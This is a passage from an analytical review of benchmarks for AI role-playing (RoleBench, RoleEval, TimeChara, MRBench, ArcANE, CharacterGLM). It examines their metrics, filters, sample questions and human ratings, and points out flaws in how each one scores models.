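SPE also reflects wording that has little to do with knowledge. A version of RoleLLaMA trained only on the general questions, answered in character, scored 21.4, which is 4 points below LLaMA-7B with no role-play training. The training probably taught the model a brisk manner of answering that matches GPT-3.5's wording less well, and is unlikely to have removed its knowledge of characters such as Shrek. Wang and colleagues note that the Context-Instruct answers have a less distinct speaking style than RoleGPT's. In the Chinese test, ChatGLM2, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 31.0 before any role-play training, against 24.8 for RoleGPT. A Chinese model might have more information about the Monkey King than GPT-4 does, but part of that gap could also be due to wording.

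In one example, the question is what Jack Sparrow's most prized possession is. RoleLLaMA names his ship, the *Black Pearl*, and RoleGPT names his compass, which points to whatever its holder wants most. Wang and colleagues count only the ship as right and call RoleGPT's answer a gap in knowledge, though a fan could defend the compass. More strangely, RoleGPT, which is supposed to be speaking as Sparrow, says the compass once belonged to the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow. Under Rouge-L, the right ship would count only as a couple of matching words, and the slip might even raise the score if the reference answer contained Sparrow's name.

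### When a correct answer sounds like the character

RAW has a different problem, because its reference answers are plain. If the stored answer to the Lecter question were "There are three items in the list", his "Three, my dear" reply would score 21. A plain reply with the wrong number, "There are four items in the list", would score 86. If the stored answer were the numeral 3, Lecter's reply would score 0, since the program counts "three" and "3" as different words.

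Sounding more like the character therefore tends to raise a reply's CUS and lower its RAW, because both metrics score the same reply and the added style is text that the plain answer doesn't contain. This isn't obvious from the averages, because RoleGPT has the highest score on both. It is by far the strongest model in the table and tends to answer correctly and briefly, so its RAW stays high even with some added style. Between two models of similar ability, the one that stays in character less should score higher on RAW.

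Some characters shouldn't give the correct answer. In one reply to a question about the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, Stifler, the crude student from *American Pie*, swears and asks whether he looks like a scientist. The annotators approved the set of replies that includes this one, but RAW would score this reply close to zero. Wang and colleagues could have measured correctness without this side effect by having a person or a program look for the right answer anywhere in the reply, at least for questions with a single answer.

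Wang and colleagues mention few of these problems. Apart from the single-turn format, they list only two limitations, the restriction to English and Chinese and the dependence on publicly available scripts. They warn in a footnote that comparing RoleLLaMA with RoleGPT may not be fair, but the reason they give is that OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training data.

### RoleBench in 2025 and 2026

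RoleBench is still used mostly as a quick check on models trained for something else. *RoleCDE*, by Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark about decisions in which a role's values conflict with ordinary morality. After fine-tuning models on such decisions, Lai and colleagues ran RoleBench to test whether the models could still role-play in general, and reported that they could. But their own comparison of benchmarks lists RoleBench as covering only style and knowledge, which they class as surface fidelity. Because Rouge-L measures even style only loosely, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the models kept their general role-playing ability.

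*Beware of Your Po!* (2025), on the safety risks of role-play fine-tuning, uses RoleBench in a similar way. It trains a separate model for each of ten characters and reports RAW and SPE but leaves out CUS, so its results don't measure speaking style. The stated reason is that a model with only one role doesn't need CUS, which is odd because a model that only plays Shrek can still fail to sound like him.

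Some RoleBench rankings of newer models are hard to believe. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks, including RoleBench. On the English questions from RoleBench's main test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.57, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 20.41. The 3.21 printed for the largest Qwen2.5 model is probably a misprint, since it matches that model's score on another benchmark one row above. On the questions for new characters, however, GPT-4 Turbo beat the small Qwen model, 25.93 to 19.04.

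RoleGPT, which used an earlier GPT-4, averaged 47.7 in the 2023 test. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts differ and the scoring programs may too. But if much of RoleGPT's score came from overlap with its own output, we would expect a drop of this size between GPT-4 versions.

Feng and colleagues also had 17 of the models reason step by step before replying. This tended to lower results on four of the benchmarks but raised them on RoleBench, where GPT-4 Turbo went from 18.57 to 27.13 on the main test. In the cases they read where reasoning had hurt, the replies had become more formal and structured and less like the character. If the same happened on RoleBench, Rouge-L gave higher scores to replies that had lost some of the character's style. They didn't check this, and the scores may have risen only because the replies became shorter and so closer in length to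 the reference answers.

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of Rouge-L in a paper about compressing long prompts, *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*. They used RoleLLM's 95 English characters as one test case and needed a score they could trust, so they ran four small models with and without the prompt that describes the character. They measured Rouge-L and also had GPT-4o compare each reply with the reference answer.

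| Model | Rouge-L without the role prompt | Rouge-L with it | Win rate without the role prompt (%) | Win rate with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.63 | 13.89 | 17.67 | 47.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.31 | 13.46 | 41.77 | 65.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.15 | 12.75 | 60.37 | 69.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.37 | 10.96 | 38.75 | 94.50 |

Without a prompt telling it to play a character, Qwen3-4B answered a question meant for Jack Sparrow like someone explaining a film. With the prompt, it answered as Sparrow, and GPT-4o's preference for its answers more than doubled across the test. Its Rouge-L score fell even though it had started to play the role, so Rouge-L is not a good measure of role-playing.

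Dong and colleagues suggest that Rouge-L may have been adequate when models still struggled to produce relevant replies. Their results fit that idea, because only the smallest model's Rouge-L rises noticeably with the prompt. It would also explain why the scores looked sensible in 2023, when the models in the table ranged from an untuned LLaMA-7B to GPT-4. The win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and a 94.5% win rate for a 4-billion-parameter model over GPT-4's answers should raise some doubt about them. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the prompt had an equally large effect on Qwen3-4B, raising its win rate from 46.25% to 98.26%.

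Adding sample exchanges to the role prompt, as RoleGPT does, also looks less certain to help in these tests. When Dong and colleagues added them, the win rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 94.50% to 76.24%, and none of the other three models improved. The exchanges had been a large part of RoleGPT's success with GPT-4 as the judge in 2023. Wang and colleagues had already found that the exchanges didn't help their own smaller models. RoleLLaMA scored 38.1 on SPE with only a description and catchphrases, and 36.7 with retrieved dialogue.

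Newer benchmarks have mostly dropped single questions and stored reference answers. In their 2026 survey, Wang, Chen and Xiao treat the imitation of speaking style as an earlier stage of the field, before researchers turned to personality, memory and decisions. *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has 80 characters, some with detailed backgrounds and others with only a few simple traits, and more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue in English and Chinese. A judge model scores the replies in multi-turn conversations, mainly on whether the character gives the user what they wanted. Because this method doesn't need a reference answer, none of the models being tested has to write one.

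## Testing what a character knows and should not know

A model can sound just like Naruto, the teenage ninja of the Japanese comic series, and still get his life story wrong. RoleBench's SPE score is a poor check for such errors because it depends on how an answer is worded. RoleEval avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions.

Role-playing also requires a model to hold back what its character doesn't know. A model playing Naruto at the start of his story shouldn't reveal how it ends. RoleEval doesn't test this, but several later benchmarks do.

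### RoleEval's questions

Shen and colleagues compiled 20 questions about each of 300 characters. RoleEval-Global covers 200 internationally known characters, and RoleEval-Chinese covers 100 who are popular mainly in China. Each set is divided equally among five categories: celebrities, anime and comics, films and television, games, and fiction. The characters include Aristotle, Taylor Swift, Super Mario and Jane Eyre. Annotators used only facts on which online encyclopedias agreed, and they supplied a link for each question. They wrote the 6,000 questions in Chinese, GPT-4 translated them into English, and human translators corrected the names.

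For each character, 17 questions are about a single fact, such as an ability, a relative or an event. The other three require the model to combine facts. The table gives an example of each less obvious type.

| Type | Question | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which of these is not one of Naruto's ninja techniques? | Universal Pull; Shadow Clone Jutsu; Sexy Jutsu; Rasengan | Universal Pull |
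| Non-occurrence | When did Naruto reach the rank of Chūnin? | During the Fourth Great Ninja War; never; during Pain's invasion; after Team 7's mission | Never |
| Multi-step: relationship | What was the cameo role of Hailey Bieber's husband in *Men in Black 3*? | Alien; police officer; doctor; teacher | Alien |
| Multi-step: participant | Who conquered both Persia and Egypt? | Alexander the Great; Philip II; Cambyses II; Amyntas III | Alexander the Great |
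| Multi-step: timeline | Which of these came before Donald Trump's investment in the New Jersey Generals? | Selling Trump Shuttle; buying the Plaza Hotel; completing the Hyatt hotel; winning the presidency | Completing the Hyatt hotel |

The non-occurrence question tests whether a model accepts a false premise. If a model is asked when Naruto passed the Chūnin exam, any date is wrong, because he becomes leader of his village without ever passing it. A similar question is why Leonardo da Vinci didn't give his manuscripts to his pupil Francesco Melzi, and the answer options include the fact that he did.

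The answer key contains at least one mistake. Shen and colleagues illustrate the timeline type with a question about which event comes before Quasimodo's whipping in *The Hunchback of Notre-Dame*, and their answer is that Esmeralda gives him water. In the novel, she does this after the whipping, while he is still on the pillory. The other three events come even later, so none of the options is right. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but this one got past both the annotators and the checks.

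### A filter built around GPT-4

Shen and colleagues wanted questions of moderate difficulty that would separate strong models from weak ones. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on each character's questions and used the results as immediate feedback for the annotators. If x is the share that GPT-4 answers correctly and y is the share that GPT-3.5 answers correctly, they kept the questions only when

0.30 ≤ x ≤ 0.90

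y ≤ 0.80

x − y ≥ 0.15

If GPT-4 gets 14 of a character's 20 questions right and GPT-3.5 gets 10, then x is 0.70, y is 0.50, and the lead is 0.20, so the questions pass. If GPT-3.5 gets 12 right instead, the lead is only 0.10 and the questions fail, although both scores are moderate. They also fail if GPT-4 gets 19 right, because 0.95 is above its limit.

The limit on GPT-3.5's score is redundant. GPT-4 can score at most 0.90 and GPT-3.5 must score at least 0.15 lower, so GPT-3.5 can't score above 0.75 on any set that meets the other conditions.

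More importantly, the filter builds a GPT-4 lead over GPT-3.5 into the test. In the main experiments, the same versions of the two models were 17 to 24 points apart, depending on the character set and the language. That gap reflects how Shen and colleagues chose the questions, so it can't count as a finding about the models.

The filter also lowers GPT-3.5's score relative to other developers' models, because it removed questions that were too easy for GPT-3.5 but not those that were too easy for their models. Baichuan2-7B, a small open Chinese model, scored 48.8% on the global set in Chinese, against 48.7% for GPT-3.5. It is harder to tell whether the filter helped GPT-4 overall, since questions on which GPT-4 guessed well were more likely to pass, but the 90% limit worked against it.

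### What the scores showed

For open models, Shen and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the next piece of text as the model's choice. For closed models, a program extracted the letter from the reply. The table shows the five-shot results, in which five solved questions about other characters come before the real one. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4-1106 are the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4.

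| Model | Global set, in Chinese (%) | Global set, in English (%) | Chinese set, in Chinese (%) | Chinese set, in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 48.7 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 72.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 36.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen-72B | 67.5 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Yi-34B | 65.8 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 53.5 |

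The effect of language is more instructive than the percentages, which are mainly of historical interest because all of these models are from 2023. Qwen-72B, a Chinese open model, beat both versions of GPT-4 on Chinese characters when the questions were in Chinese, but scored 16 points lower when the same questions were in English. GPT-3.5 scored 10 points higher on the global set in English than in Chinese. Each model evidently had facts that it could use in one language but not the other. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models hadn't fully connected a character's names in the two languages. A developer may find that a character who is well informed in Chinese is vague about its own life in English.

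The models' ranking also depended on the kind of character. On the Chinese set, tested in Chinese, Qwen-72B led GPT-4-1106 by 74.0% to 63.0% on characters from fiction, but GPT-4-1106 was slightly ahead on anime and games. Many of those characters have English-speaking fans, whose discussions were probably in GPT-4's training text.

The multi-step questions weren't consistently harder than the others. On the global set in English, GPT-4-0613 answered 77.3% of the multi-step questions correctly and 75.8% of the single-fact ones. GPT-3.5 scored 61.5% and 57.9%. A question that needs two facts should be harder than one that needs one, unless the facts are better known or the model can skip a step. Alexander is by far the most famous conqueror of the four options, so a model could pick him without knowing who took Egypt. The scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

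Unlike tests based on conversation, RoleEval works on a model that hasn't yet been trained to chat, so a developer can use it to find out whether the model has the facts before spending money on fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues tested saved copies of two Chinese models from different stages of their training. The earliest copies, trained on 220 billion and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), did barely better than guessing, and later copies improved steadily.

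In RoleEval, the model answers questions about characters but never plays them, so the benchmark measures only a precondition of role-playing. A model could answer every question about Jane Eyre correctly and still give her a voice that doesn't fit her. It could also do badly on the questions but play her well when a profile supplies the facts. For some roles, a high score is a bad sign. A model playing Harry Potter, one of RoleEval's characters, at age eleven shouldn't be able to answer most questions about his life.

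### Knowledge from outside the character's world

Shao, Li and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" in *Character-LLM* (2023) for cases where a model playing a role shows knowledge that doesn't fit the character's identity or period, as when Julius Caesar discusses his favourite film. One of the paper's questions to Beethoven is whether he can write code in Python. Counts of out-of-character replies, such as CharacterGLM's, include these mistakes but don't separate them from others.

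Shao and colleagues train models to play their characters rather than relying on a prompt alone. Training could teach a model when its character ought to be puzzled, which scripts and encyclopedias seldom show. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) compare Character-LLM with their own benchmark and note that Character-LLM's training data includes questions about events that never happened, but its test doesn't. They also classify its 1,307 test questions and find that only 57 are about the character's future, all of them from a different era or a different story.

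Questions like these are easy to recognise as out of place, because Python has nothing to do with Beethoven's life. A spoiler is much harder for a model to notice, because the characters, places and tone all belong to the right story and only the timing is wrong.

Training is also an awkward way to prevent spoilers, because a character's knowledge changes from chapter to chapter and a developer might have to train a separate model for each moment. TimeChara has 219 such moments. Ahn and colleagues considered it impractical to train for all of them, so they tested models with prompts instead.

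Some users who have finished the Harry Potter books may enjoy talking to a Harry who remembers all of them. Ahn and colleagues argue for setting the character at a fixed point in the story because it makes the story more absorbing, avoids spoilers for people who are still reading or waiting for a new adaptation, and suits fans who write their own continuations from a chosen point. Knowledge of later events is therefore an error only if the user or the profile has set such a point.

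### TimeChara

Ahn and colleagues chose 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, partly because leading models already had good knowledge of these books. They used GPT-4 Turbo to extract scenes, summarise each in one sentence and list who was present. They then inserted the summaries into 18 question templates, such as "Tell me your feelings when", and generated other questions with freer wording. This produced 10,895 test items.

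The right answer depends on which character is speaking and when. Suppose an interviewer asks characters at Christmas of their first school year whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak. Ron was in the room and should remember it, while Hermione was away and should say she didn't see it. If asked the same question that September, Harry should have no idea what it refers to. A program can work out which case applies once the scene has a date and a list of participants.

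Other items cover a character's general knowledge of the past, such as who Dobby is. Some of these contain a false premise, as when the interviewer asks Harry, who is in Gryffindor, how he came to be in Slytherin.

GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. For each reply, it receives a label describing what the character should and shouldn't know, and it scores the reply 1 if it is consistent with the label and 0 if it isn't. Ahn and colleagues compared the judge's scores with their own ratings of 300 replies and found that the judge was more accurate with the label than without it. This is an important improvement on Character-LLM's method, in which the judge relies on its own memory of the character's life.

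The main comparison used 600 items to save money. The prompt told the model which moment it was in and not to mention anything later. The figures in the table are percentages of consistent replies.

| Model and method | Later events | Events the character missed | Events the character took part in | Other past facts | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
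| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompt only | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt only | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, retrieval without a date limit | 33.5 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, retrieval from earlier events only | 50.0 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Narrative-Experts | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
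| GPT-4o, Narrative-Experts | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

GPT-4o, the best model that OpenAI offered in May 2024, correctly answered 90% of questions about events in which its character took part. It failed more than half of the questions about later events, despite a warning in the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did much worse on the character's past but about as well on later events, where it beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. This is probably because its training left it with less information from the books, so it had less to reveal about later events.

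Retrieval, the method behind ChatHaruhi, made spoilers more common when the search could return passages from any point in the story. Restricting the search to earlier events merely returned the score to about its level without retrieval. That makes sense because the model had learned the rest of the story in training, and restricting the search doesn't remove that knowledge.

### Working out the date first

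Ahn and colleagues propose a method called Narrative-Experts. Before replying, the model identifies the book and chapter that the question is about and decides whether the scene is in the character's future. If it isn't, the model decides whether the character was present. The result goes into the prompt as a hint. For a future scene, the hint is an instruction not to answer the question or mention anything that happens after the character's point in the story.

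With these hints, GPT-4 Turbo's score on later events roughly doubled, from 46.5% to 92.5%. The model could already date the scenes but didn't use that ability while speaking as the character. A general instruction to think step by step raised the score only to 48.5%. The weaker models gained less from Narrative-Experts, probably because they were worse at placing scenes in the story. GPT-3.5 rose from 29.0% to 47.5% and Mistral from 44.5% to 55.0%.

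The method takes several model calls per reply, and a wrong hint can make a character deny its own past, which is probably why GPT-4o's score on events the character took part in fell from 90% to 83%. The judge's ratings for personality also fell slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02 on a scale of 1 to 7. Ahn and colleagues explain that a character who doesn't know something has less chance to show its personality, and that the judge seemed to rate replies higher when they disclosed too much. A benchmark that rated only personality could therefore give higher scores to characters that reveal things they shouldn't know.

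Some of TimeChara's questions are also rather artificial. In one, the interviewer asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts, which happens in the second book. Anyone who asks this already knows about the car, so the question tests whether the model will contradict the interviewer. A question such as "Who is your wife?" is a better check for leaks because the model would have to supply the later fact itself.

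### Errors that sound familiar

Models are also bad at noticing mistakes about a character's past. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) tested whether models could detect errors in questions while playing a role. The best accuracy was 64.98%. Some errors concerned things the character knows, as in the question about Harry and Slytherin, and others concerned things the character couldn't know. Accuracy was about 20% lower on errors about things the character knows.

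The researchers' explanation is that the model processes a question with a small mistake much like a correct one. To test this, they compared the internal states of LLaMA3-8B, an open model, as it processed correct and incorrect versions of the same question. The states for correct questions overlapped heavily with those for questions containing errors about things the character knows, which suggests that the model reacted to the familiar subject and missed the wrong detail.

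This result may have the same cause as TimeChara's, although the two seem to conflict. In TimeChara, a character's future was the hardest subject and its own experiences the easiest. An event from a later book involves the same people and places as the character's past, so it probably looks as familiar to the model as a slightly altered memory does, unlike a question to Beethoven about Python. If so, tests that use only smartphones and computers will overstate how well models stay within a character's knowledge.

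### Leaks and refusals in MRBench

In TimeChara, the interviewer's question comes without any conversation before it. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, put such questions into existing dialogue. Their benchmark, MRBench, uses scenes from ten English and six Chinese novels, including *Treasure Island* and *Journey to the West*. One part of it, which they call Bounding, has 200 items in each language. For each item, they keep the conversation as it is but replace the other speaker's last line with a question that the character shouldn't be able to answer. It is about either a later event in the story or a subject outside the character's knowledge. (Another part of MRBench hides the characters' names.)

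GPT-4.1-mini gives each reply two scores from 1 to 10. The score for answer leakage is high if the reply doesn't reveal the forbidden information. The score for controlled response is high if the character recognises that the question is outside its knowledge and expresses uncertainty or declines to answer. The distinction is useful because a reply can avoid the true answer by inventing a false one. For example, if Tom Sawyer confidently makes up a date for the Moon landing, he hasn't leaked the answer, but he has still claimed to know something he can't.

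Wang, You and colleagues don't publish the judge's scores directly in their main results. They had one person rate 50 replies per language on each measure, fitted a straight line between the person's scores and the judge's, and used the line to convert all the other scores. For answer leakage in English, the line is

converted score = 4.464 + 0.446 × judge's score

A perfect 10 from the judge therefore becomes 8.92, and a 1 becomes 4.91. The next table shows the judge's scores and the converted scores for three models in English, all using the prompt that Wang, You and colleagues designed. GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI model from 2025, and the two Qwen3 models are open models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The judge's scores for GPT-5.2 were calculated from its converted scores.

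| Model | Leakage, converted | Leakage, judge's score | Controlled response, converted | Controlled response, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 10.0 | 7.47 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.88 | 9.9 | 6.92 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.65 | 9.4 | 6.54 | 5.5 |
| Highest possible | 8.92 | 10.0 | 7.79 | 10.0 |

GPT-5.2 scores at the top of the scale on leakage, and even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, comes close. Models may have become much better at not revealing later events since TimeChara, but the smallest model may lack the answers, as with Mistral. MRBench's prompt also gives detailed instructions for handling questions about later events, so the high scores don't show that a model would avoid leaks as well if it were simply asked to play Tom Sawyer.

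The models differ in controlled response. The judge's scores for the largest and smallest models are 3.4 points apart, but converting them with a line fitted to the human rater's scores reduces the gap to 0.9. Such a line is flatter when the two sets of scores agree less, and here their correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The small differences in the published scores therefore partly reflect the judge's limited agreement with the rater, and don't show that the models are nearly equal. The rater had also helped to design the scoring rules, so someone else might have agreed with the judge even less.

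The special prompt made little difference to Qwen3-8B in this part of the benchmark. The model's average over the two measures and both languages was 7.84 with an ordinary character description and 7.85 with the special prompt. Its score for controlled response rose in English and fell in Chinese. Wang, You and colleagues write that the gains from their prompt often concentrate in selecting relevant memories and staying within the character's knowledge, but that isn't true of Qwen3-8B.

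The rules for controlled response also favour polite, forthright characters. A reply earns a 10 for refusing politely and explicitly because of the limits of the character's memory, but many characters would laugh at the question, change the subject or boast. The prompt and the general definition of the measure both allow reasonable speculation, but the description of a perfect reply mentions only refusal and uncertainty. A judge that follows that description closely could mark down a reply that suits the character better.

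Scores for staying within a character's knowledge correlated only weakly with scores for natural, coherent acting (0.11 in English and 0.14 in Chinese). This is partly because nearly all the knowledge scores are high and so vary little. The weak correlation is still a good reason to test the two separately, since a well-acted reply may reveal something the character should not know, such as how the story ends.

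### Characters who change their minds

A model could avoid every spoiler and still play a character at the wrong age. Eleven-year-old Harry doesn't know what happens in the later books, but he also has different values and reacts differently to people than he does when he is older. *ArcANE* focuses on these changes in values and reactions. It describes 570 arcs for 87 characters from 19 novels. Each arc follows one way a character develops, such as from suspicion to trust, through several phases.

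A test item presents the same situation at every phase of the character's arc. In one item, a former bully contacts Harry after ten years and asks for help. Harry's arc runs from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them, so he should refuse at an early phase, hesitate in the middle and agree at a late one. The model can't copy the answer from a passage in the books or work it out from a plot fact alone. Other items use scenes from the novel or new situations in its world.

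The main experiments in *ArcANE* use 1,754 of its 4,854 items, from five novels. A judge model scores the action and reasoning in each reply from 1 to 100 against a reference for the same phase. It also checks whether the replies change in the right direction from phase to phase. None of these measures directly checks for spoilers, so *ArcANE* supplements TimeChara.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from 2026, scored 52.4 for its portrayal of the character's values when it had only the character's name and the current chapter. Adding a warning about later events, as in the kind of prompt used in TimeChara, did not improve the score (52.1). The best of the other methods, which added material from the story so far, reached 57.7. A description of the arc up to the current chapter raised the score to 62.4.

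The arc helped most in situations outside the character's world, such as the one with the bully, where the text of the novel was least useful. It added 7.7 points to the best alternative there, but only 0.5 for scenes taken from the book, because a search could already find the relevant passage.

For two of the three models in a smaller experiment, the name of each line of development and a label for the current phase worked nearly as well as the full description, at about a fortieth of the length. An arc from another character in the same novel didn't have this effect, so the format alone wasn't responsible. As with Narrative-Experts, most of the benefit came from a short statement of where the character stands in the story. These models seem to have learned a good deal about how characters develop, but they don't reliably identify the current stage without being told.

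Training can help as well. *ArcANE* fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on pairs of replies in which both suit the character but only one suits the phase, a subtler distinction than whether a character could ever have known something. With the arc in the prompt, the model's score rose from 50.1 to 60.4, close to that of the much larger DeepSeek model. The novels in the test weren't in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than how particular characters develop.

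These results are partly circular because the same automatic process produced both the arcs in the prompts and the reference replies, so a model that receives the arc has seen the interpretation that the judge will apply. Human annotators did review the arcs used in the main test and approved 205 of 223. Three annotators also found 87.1% of a sample of the judge's verdicts plausible. Their own scores on 50 replies correlated at 0.96 with the judge's, but they could see the judge's verdicts while scoring, which makes the close agreement much less impressive.

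Annotators' approval also doesn't make an interpretation the only reasonable one, as *ArcANE* acknowledges. It places Harry's forgiving phase in the fifth book. Near the end of that book, he tries to use a torture curse on the woman who has just killed his godfather. A model that had him turn the bully away at that point would lose marks, though many readers would think it had understood him.

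## Human ratings of long conversations

A knowledge test can detect when a model playing Harry Potter discusses events the character hasn't lived through yet, but it can't show whether people would want to keep talking to the model. To assess this, Zhou and colleagues had annotators hold conversations of at least 20 turns with CharacterGLM and competing models. The annotators judged the replies by the character's profile and their own taste, without reference answers.

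### What went into CharacterGLM

Zhou and colleagues describe each character by attributes and behaviours, and their consistency score is the mean of a score for each. A character who remembers her whole family but has lost her accent should therefore score somewhere in the middle.

The characters fall into four categories. "Celebrities" and "games and videos", which also covers novels and films, consist mostly of named characters. "Daily life" and "virtual love" consist mostly of invented ones, such as a roommate or an overbearing boss.

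The training dialogues came from four sources. Paid workers talked in pairs, one playing a character of their choice and the other an acquaintance of that character or an ordinary user. GPT-4 wrote other dialogues, which workers made more colloquial because the Chinese was too formal. Workers also extracted two-person dialogues from novels and scripts by hand, because a program could easily lose the context or mishandle a third speaker. Finally, users talked to an early version of the model and edited any reply they didn't like until it suited them.

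The released set of 1,034 dialogues with 250 characters contains only conversations between paired workers, which average just under 16 exchanges each. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the conversations that users edited, which may have affected the results a lot. CharacterGLM learned from those conversations to write replies that users like, and the tests then measured how much annotators liked its replies. It is reasonable to train a model for its purpose, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 as a general assistant.

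### Rating the whole conversation

In the main rating test, the ten annotators tried their characters on three sizes of CharacterGLM and ten models from other developers, then rated each model from 1 to 5 overall and on six criteria. The table omits two criteria, safety and correctness. Engagement means how well the replies hold the user's interest, and quality means their fluency and coherence. MiniMax is a Chinese company's role-playing model, and SparkDesk is a general Chinese chatbot.

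| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.97 | 4.03 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| SparkDesk | 3.54 | 3.71 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 4.10 |
| CharacterGLM-12B | 3.33 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 3.67 |
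| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 3.49 |

CharacterGLM-66B's overall lead over GPT-4 is tiny. Its average of 4.21 could not come from 20 whole-number ratings, one for each character, but all 13 overall averages are consistent with 39 ratings per model. If each model received 39, CharacterGLM-66B's ratings total 164 and GPT-4's total 162, so one annotator giving a 5 instead of a 3 could account for the difference.

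In a larger study, *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated 100 conversations per model on the same scale. The best average was 3.38. GPT-5.4's 3.31 was not significantly lower, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.24 was. Zhou and colleagues had far fewer ratings, so the gap of 0.06 between CharacterGLM-66B and GPT-4 is no evidence that either model is better. They describe the two models as comparable, and their ratings don't support a much stronger claim.

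The models differ more on the separate qualities. GPT-4 scored higher on consistency, and CharacterGLM-66B scored 0.33 higher on human-likeness and 0.26 higher on engagement. These gaps are still small for the number of ratings, but they are in the same direction as those in the other two evaluations.

The correctness scores are doubtful. Six models, including GPT-4 and CharacterGLM-6B, tied at 4.87, but a model with 6 billion parameters is unlikely to have made up facts as rarely as GPT-4 did. When the model plays a roommate or a boyfriend, annotators may have few facts to check.

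CharacterGLM-6B is also the only version that Zhou and colleagues released for download. Eight of the ten outside models had higher overall ratings, so a researcher who downloads CharacterGLM gets a much weaker model than the one that matched GPT-4.

Annotators who create the characters themselves can catch contradictions that a stranger skimming the transcript might miss. Someone who has just decided that a character grew up by the sea, for example, will notice if the character later claims never to have seen it. But the annotator is also the only authority on the character, and may forgive a reply that departs from the profile in a way they like. Zhou and colleagues do not report how closely the annotators agreed.

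They also don't say whether the annotators knew which model they were talking to, which matters when a team tests its own product. Some later studies are more careful. Zhu hid the model's identity from five student raters and recruited only people familiar with at least one of the characters. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested their own model, which came within 0.01 of first place, but their annotators rated blind.

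### Marking every turn

An overall rating doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore marked every turn of the conversations for six features. Five are faults: replies that are out of character, contradict something, repeat earlier content, are incoherent or incomplete, or add no information. The sixth, proactivity, is a merit, and means that the character steers the conversation. Each feature gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it isn't, and a model's score for the feature is the percentage of its turns that got a 1. The total adds up the faults and subtracts proactivity, so lower is better. For the top two models in the ratings, the sums are

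CharacterGLM-66B: 8.0 + 1.2 + 5.3 + 2.9 + 3.4 − 5.1 = 15.7

GPT-4: 3.5 + 1.0 + 17.3 + 8.5 + 0.0 − 1.0 = 29.3

| Model | Out of character | Contradiction | Repetition | Low quality | Low information | Proactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 8.0 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| MiniMax | 10.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 29.3 |
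| Qwen-14B | 6.0 | 0.3 | 27.8 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 36.0 |
| SparkDesk | 18.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 102.1 |

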